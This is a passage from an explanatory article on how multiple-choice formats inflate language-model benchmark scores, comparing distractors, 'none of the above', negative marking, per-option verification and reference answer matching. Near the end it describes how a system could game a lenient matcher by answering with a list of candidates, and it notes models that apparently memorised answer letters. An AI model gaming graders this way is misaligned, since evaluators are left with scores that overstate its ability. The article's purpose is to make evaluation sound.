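The pass mark also affects another of their findings. When the Gaia system searched without the options and saw them only at the final step, it recovered 79% to 100% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. With a pass mark of 50, the range is 33% to 100%. The large recovery on every benchmark therefore depends partly on how strictly the judges' ratings were converted into right and wrong, which repeated scoring runs would not have revealed.

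## Changing the options, the scoring rule or the answer format

An evaluator can change the test so that it inflates scores less, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. The smallest changes replace or add options, larger ones change how many points an answer earns, and the largest removes the options.

### Adding more and harder distractors

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, compared with four in MMLU, but a classifier trained on the MMLU-Pro options without the questions still scored 41% (chance is 10%). Raman and colleagues gave models only the answer options and rescaled the scores for chance. Nearly all non-reasoning models did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, though they still scored around 5% to 10%, and two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro.

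Extra distractors help only if a solver can't discard them on sight. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro about the total entropy change when nitrogen gas doubles its volume reversibly at constant temperature. Nine of the ten options are numbers followed by "J/K", and the key is a bare "0". Gemma 3 27B missed this clue. It calculated the change for the gas alone, 2.88 J/K, and picked 3.2 J/K as the closest option. It made the same mistake without the options. Its multiple-choice answer counted as wrong only because a distractor lay near its result. A dense list of plausible numbers can therefore limit the credit gained by rounding a wrong result to the nearest option, whether the system or a mapper does the rounding, even if something else about the list gives the key away.

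In April 2026, *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* took this approach much further. Each item has one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among correct sentences, and the model has to find the faulty one. The researchers used the same 30 faulty sentences throughout. For each sentence and list length, they ran 1,000 trials with freshly drawn distractors in a new order. These are the results when the distractors covered the full range of difficulty:

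| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% |

HyperCLOVAX-Think beat A.X-4.0 with four options but lost to it by 35 points with 100 options. On the long lists, HyperCLOVAX-Think and EXAONE-4.0 often chose an option by its position. They picked one of the first ten options more often than the correct answer appeared there, by 53 and 31 percentage points respectively. The researchers also padded the prompts with irrelevant text to check whether length alone caused the decline. The scores of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 stayed fairly stable with padding, so their main difficulty was telling so many similar sentences apart.

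The paper treats the decline as a sign that low-option scores overstate competence, but a longer list is also a harder task. Suppose a model can tell the faulty sentence from any one correct sentence 99% of the time. If each comparison is independent, it finds the faulty sentence among four options with probability 0.99³, or 97%, and among 100 with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Its score falls this far even though it used no shortcut on the short list. The task also has no free-form version to compare with, because the options contain all the material. The experiment is good evidence that long lists separate models that score similarly on short ones, but it can't show how much of a four-option score is inflation.

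Writing 99 good distractors is rarely practical outside a task like this. Eltahir and colleagues make longer lists from existing items by pooling the options of several questions. The main danger is that an option written for one question may also answer another. To find such cases, they show three models each question with its correct answer and the whole pool, and flag the question if two of the models name another option that fits.

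Pooling the options can change which model scores higher. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B beat Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by 72.5% to 69.1% in the ordinary format, but with pooled options it scored 51.8% to Flash-Lite's 59.7%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fell only from 89.8% to 88.6%.

### Offering "none of the above"

A "none of the above" option gives a system an answer to choose when its result is not listed. In the freezer item, where the options are 51, 96, 153 and 204, a system that calculates 144 may choose the closest option, 153, which is the key. If "none of the above" replaces 204, the same system can choose it and is correctly marked wrong. But if "none of the above" replaces the key, the system chooses it and is marked right, although 144 is wrong.

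For this reason, the new option should be correct about as often as any other. Raman and colleagues made it the correct answer in 1/k of the questions, where k is the number of options, and in the rest they substituted it for a random wrong option. With four options, a system that always reached a wrong answer that wasn't listed, and so always chose the new option, would score 25%, no better than guessing.

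In their choices-only test, this change cut the lead of reasoning models over non-reasoning ones from 12.63 points to 5.29. Part of the reduction may come from a poor guessing strategy. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 55.82% of the time and non-reasoning models 30.05%, but it was correct only 25% of the time. The reasoning models' traces suggest that they often thought they were facing a trick question. If those choices were blind guesses, they were right a quarter of the time, and the reasoning models could show an advantage only on the other 44% of questions. That alone could cut the lead by about half, even if the remaining options gave away as much as before.

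When the question was visible, DeepSeek-R1 70B chose "none of the above" too rarely rather than too often. It chose this option in only 58% of the cases where the option was correct, and in the rest it mostly picked a wrong option. When it did choose "none of the above", it was right 85% of the time.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in 28 models on MMLU. Making "none of the above" the correct answer lowered performance by 30% to 50%, regardless of model size. The drop was 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. A plausible reason is that a calculation gives a definite result to look for, whereas the correct answer in business ethics may only be the best of four debatable statements. Once that statement is removed, the next best can look acceptable.

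Liu and colleagues, who studied the effect of removing and rewriting answer options, found that models' reasoning contradicted their final answer in 18% of ordinary multiple-choice responses and in 50% when the correct answer was "none of the above". In one case, the model concluded that the answer was "forest", which was no longer listed, and then chose "home". Models also often chose the letter that had originally been correct, which could mean that they had memorised the test.

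Some of these errors may come from models obeying the instruction to choose an option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple additions with two wrong options, no "none of the above", and an instruction to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o never objected or gave the right sum, although it scored 100% when one option was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did either, but when warned that the answer might be missing, it did so 99% of the time. These models are now old, but the experiment shows how strongly an instruction can affect whether a model rejects a list of options. A fall in accuracy after adding "none of the above" therefore reflects both the loss of shortcuts and a reluctance to reject all the other options, so it is a poor estimate of inflation by itself.

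### Penalising wrong answers

An evaluator can also keep the options and change the points. Under *negative marking*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1), and an abstention by the system earns 0. With four options, a blind guess is worth

1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0

on average, so guessing brings no benefit. But a solver who can rule out some distractors still gains from guessing among the rest. If j options remain, including the key, the expected score is

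1/j − (1 − 1/j)/(k − 1) = (k − j)/(j(k − 1)).

With k = 4, that is 1/9 of a point when three options remain and 1/3 when two do. In the freezer item, someone who sees that more than 144 samples must be left can rule out 51 and 96. They can then guess between 153 and 204 and earn a third of a point on average without calculating the answer. A system that rounds 144 to the nearest option, 153, earns the full point. The penalty cancels the average gain from blind guessing, but not the gain from ruling out options first or from the other ways in which options help.

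If a system never abstains, the penalty doesn't even change the ranking. For accuracy p, its score is

p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (kp − 1)/(k − 1),

which is ordinary accuracy rescaled for chance. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), an August 2026 comparison of scoring rules on 31 models, gives an example. GPT-5 scored 93.8% on MMLU under the ordinary rule, which rescales to 91.7%, and 92.0% under negative marking. GPT models rarely abstained, so the penalty gave little new information about them.

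Command-R+ abstained more than any other model. Its ordinary score of 75.1% rescales to 66.8%, but it got only 61.8% under negative marking, probably because it abstained on many questions where its best guess would have earned points. Negative marking therefore measures both a system's knowledge and its ability to estimate whether its answers are correct.

Other rules in the study reward other behaviour:

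- *Confidence marking* has the system state a confidence level from 1 to 3. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The expected scores are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6, so level 2 pays best when the chance of being right is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above that.
- *Probability scoring* has the system assign a probability to every option and compares these with the correct answer.
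- *Elimination scoring* has the system list the options it believes are wrong. It earns the fraction of distractors on its list, or nothing if the key is also there.
- *Answer until correct* tells the system when it is wrong and lets it try again, with fewer points for later successes.

The table shows how closely each rule's ranking of the models on ARC, the school science benchmark, matched the ranking by accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

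| Change | Rank correlation with ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Confidence marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Probability scoring | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination scoring | 0.80 |

Negative marking changed the models' ranking about as much as rewording the instructions did. The last three rules changed it more, partly because they reward other abilities. Closely bunched scores probably contributed too, since 23 of the 31 models scored between 95% and 98.1% on ARC under the ordinary rule, and tiny differences could move a model several places. Some models may also have failed to follow the unfamiliar response format. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.5% under the ordinary rule and exactly 0 under probability scoring, which looks more like unreadable output than poor judgement.

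None of these rules removes the help that options give. Elimination scoring gives credit for ruling out distractors, so it is better suited to studying partial knowledge than to reducing inflation. Answer-until-correct scoring gives the system extra information after each wrong answer, but its rankings matched those of LLM Arena, where users vote for the response they prefer, better than rankings by ordinary accuracy did (0.86 against 0.79 in one comparison on ARC). It also uses many more tokens on hard questions with many options. On SuperGPQA, the median number of input tokens rose from 1,602 to 45,695.

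### Judging each option separately

In *option-by-option verification*, the system sees the stem with one option at a time and decides whether that option is correct. It gets credit for the item only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. It can't compare options to spot the odd one out or pick the nearest. Blind guessing also succeeds less often. With four options, a system that tosses a coin for each gets credit for one item in 16 on average.

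A system can still work backwards from the options. In the freezer item, it can check 153 against the starting number and accept it without having found the answer itself. The same check rules out the three distractors.

Chandak and colleagues tested this format with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model's accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% it scored with written answers. But the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved, and the totals were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The format is therefore less useful for learning what kinds of problem a model can solve than for estimating its average accuracy.

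### Matching answers to a reference

Answer matching removes the options. In Chandak and colleagues' version, a grading model, or *matcher*, receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. The system's answer must contain everything in the reference but may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches if the reference is "dog". Numbers must agree within 1%.

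A mapper asked for the closest option maps an answer of 144 to 153, because the other options, 51, 96 and 204, are further away. A matcher has no distractors, so it compares 144 only with the correct answer, 153, and rejects it. A matcher can still be too lenient, but its leniency doesn't depend on how the distractors are spaced.

The matcher also needs the system's working less than a mapper does, because it already has the reference and doesn't have to solve the problem to interpret an answer. For reasoning models, Chandak and colleagues graded only the final answer, which the model had to put between special tags. As with a mapper, grading only the final answer keeps the matcher from finishing the system's calculation, unless that answer is itself incomplete.

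To test the method, the researchers needed to know which answers were really correct. For MATH, they used a program that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = r² + (1 − r)².

Here Pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and r is the average of the shares that they mark as correct. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because a useless grader can agree often. If a system is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth on 70% of answers. But r is then the average of 100% and 70%, or 0.85, which makes Pₑ 0.745 and π −0.18.

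| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judge without a reference, DeepSeek V3 | 0.72 |
| Option-by-option verification | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze likelihood scoring | 0.07 |

Qwen3-1.7B graded answers much better with a reference answer to match them against than DeepSeek V3 did without one, even though DeepSeek V3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Recognising that two answers are the same is much easier than working out whether an answer is right.

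The low value for multiple choice may partly reflect luck. A matcher grades the same answer that the program checks, whereas multiple choice has the model attempt the problem again. Two attempts by the same model can differ by luck, so even a format that inflated nothing would fall short of 1. But luck alone would produce errors in both directions, and in this experiment, 85% of the disagreements were cases where multiple choice gave credit and the written answer was wrong, as would be expected from inflation.

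### Checking matchers against people

A program can't check answers written in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues graded by hand about 800 responses from four models to MMLU-Pro questions, and about as many to the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Two of the researchers compared each response with the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison uses the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

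On both benchmarks, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched off, came close. Judges without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest judge's errors were acceptances of answers that people had rejected. Multiple choice and option-by-option verification did worse still. The human graders also relied on the references, so their agreement with the matchers shows that matchers compare answers well but doesn't show that the references are right.

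Accuracy on the retained GPQA-Diamond questions also fell by more than 20 points across the models when they had to write their answers, and the best model reached 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved in multiple-choice form may still leave room for improvement in free form.

Rankings among the 17 models compared also changed. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, perhaps because their developers optimised them for conversation rather than exams. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but small ones on GPQA-Diamond mean little, because with 126 questions a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4 points. Replacing one matcher with another produced no significant changes in rank.

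Matching was no more expensive than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they saw options, because they usually solved the problem first and then, if their result was not listed, tried again or went through the options one by one. With most of the matchers, the savings from shorter free-form responses covered the cost of matching.

### What answer matching can't grade

Many multiple-choice questions can't be converted to free-form questions. For MMLU-Pro, a language model first reduced about 12,000 questions to 5,500 that seemed answerable without options, and people then kept 493 of a sample of 800. If that sample is typical, about 28% of the benchmark can be converted. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions, so the remaining set covers a different mix of subjects from the original.

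Some questions have several correct answers that don't mean the same thing, and a matcher with one reference rejects all but one of them. Listing more references partly solves this. The judge in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of language knowledge for early literacy, receives one or more acceptable answers for each short-answer question. This works when the list is short, but a task such as drawing a network that contains a loop has countless correct answers. Checking the drawing for a loop is also far easier than comparing it with a reference. Matching is also poorly suited to translations, summaries and proofs, and Chandak and colleagues suggest judges with detailed marking criteria for some of these tasks.

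A system could also learn to exploit the matcher, though the researchers did not test this. Their instructions allow an answer to contain additional possible correct answers, as long as it covers the reference. A reply of "144, 153 or 204" covers 153, so a matcher that applies this rule loosely might accept it. Requiring a single final answer and rejecting lists can guard against this. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, because a system that does well only with the matcher is suspect.

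Fixed rules are less open to such tricks. Liu and colleagues sorted their rewritten questions by type. Rules graded numbers, short keywords and true-or-false judgements, and a model graded only the remaining open answers. The rules covered 70% to 96% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On 600 responses, the share of wrong answers accepted was 0.3% with this combined method and 2.0% when a model graded everything. On MMMU, however, the combined method accepted only 93.2% of right answers, while the model accepted all of them.

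For numerical problems, an evaluator can have the system write code, run it and compare the output with reference values, as Ran and colleagues did for atmospheric science. Anyone can repeat this check, and it doesn't need a second model to interpret the answer, but the result still depends on correct reference values and on how well the system programs.

Answer format also matters in training. Liu and colleagues, who had found that multiple-choice training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's free-form score, also trained the model on questions rewritten in free form. Averaged over four benchmarks, the version trained on free-form questions scored 34.0% without options, against 24.7% for the one trained on multiple choice. With options, it scored only one point lower, at 46.8% against 47.8%.

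### When multiple choice is the better choice

Balepur and colleagues criticise the multiple-choice format at length but argue against abandoning it, because its scoring is efficient and objective. Ratings by users or judges are closer to real use, but they are harder to reproduce, easy to game and difficult to extend to every subject that multiple-choice tests now cover. Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice now that small open models can match answers well, but an evaluator who switches to matching must still filter the questions and check the matcher.

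Multiple choice can also be good enough for comparing systems. Suzgun and colleagues found that their six news chatbots ranked the same in both formats, so they trust their comparisons between chatbots and treat the multiple-choice accuracies as upper bounds. But six systems with well-separated scores are easy to rank. The reversals on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond suggest that closely matched systems, or systems trained in different ways, need a free-form check.

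Balepur and colleagues consider multiple-choice questions suitable for testing reading comprehension and checking objective facts, as well as for systems whose real task is choosing, such as those that rank search results. For evaluators who want more evidence than a letter provides, they suggest having the system justify its choice, which would expose a right option chosen for a bad reason. Someone then has to grade the justifications, and reliable ways of doing so still need work.

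| Claim about the system | Suitable format | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| It selects the best of several given answers | Ordinary multiple choice, with shuffled options | Accuracy on the options alone |
| It can tell whether a proposed answer is right | Option-by-option verification | A tendency to accept or reject everything |
| It notices when no listed answer is right | "None of the above", correct in 1/k of the items | How often the system chooses it when it is wrong |
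| It knows when it is likely to be wrong | Negative marking with abstention, or confidence marking | Whether it ever abstains or lowers its confidence |
| It can produce a short factual answer | Answer matching | Vague questions, missing references and answers that list several candidates |
| It can calculate a quantity | Executed code, or a numerical rule with a stated tolerance | Errors in the reference values |
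| It can write a summary or a translation | A judge with detailed marking criteria | Agreement with human graders |
| It is better than another system at answering unaided | Free-form answers from both, graded in the same way | Whether the difference exceeds sampling and grading error |
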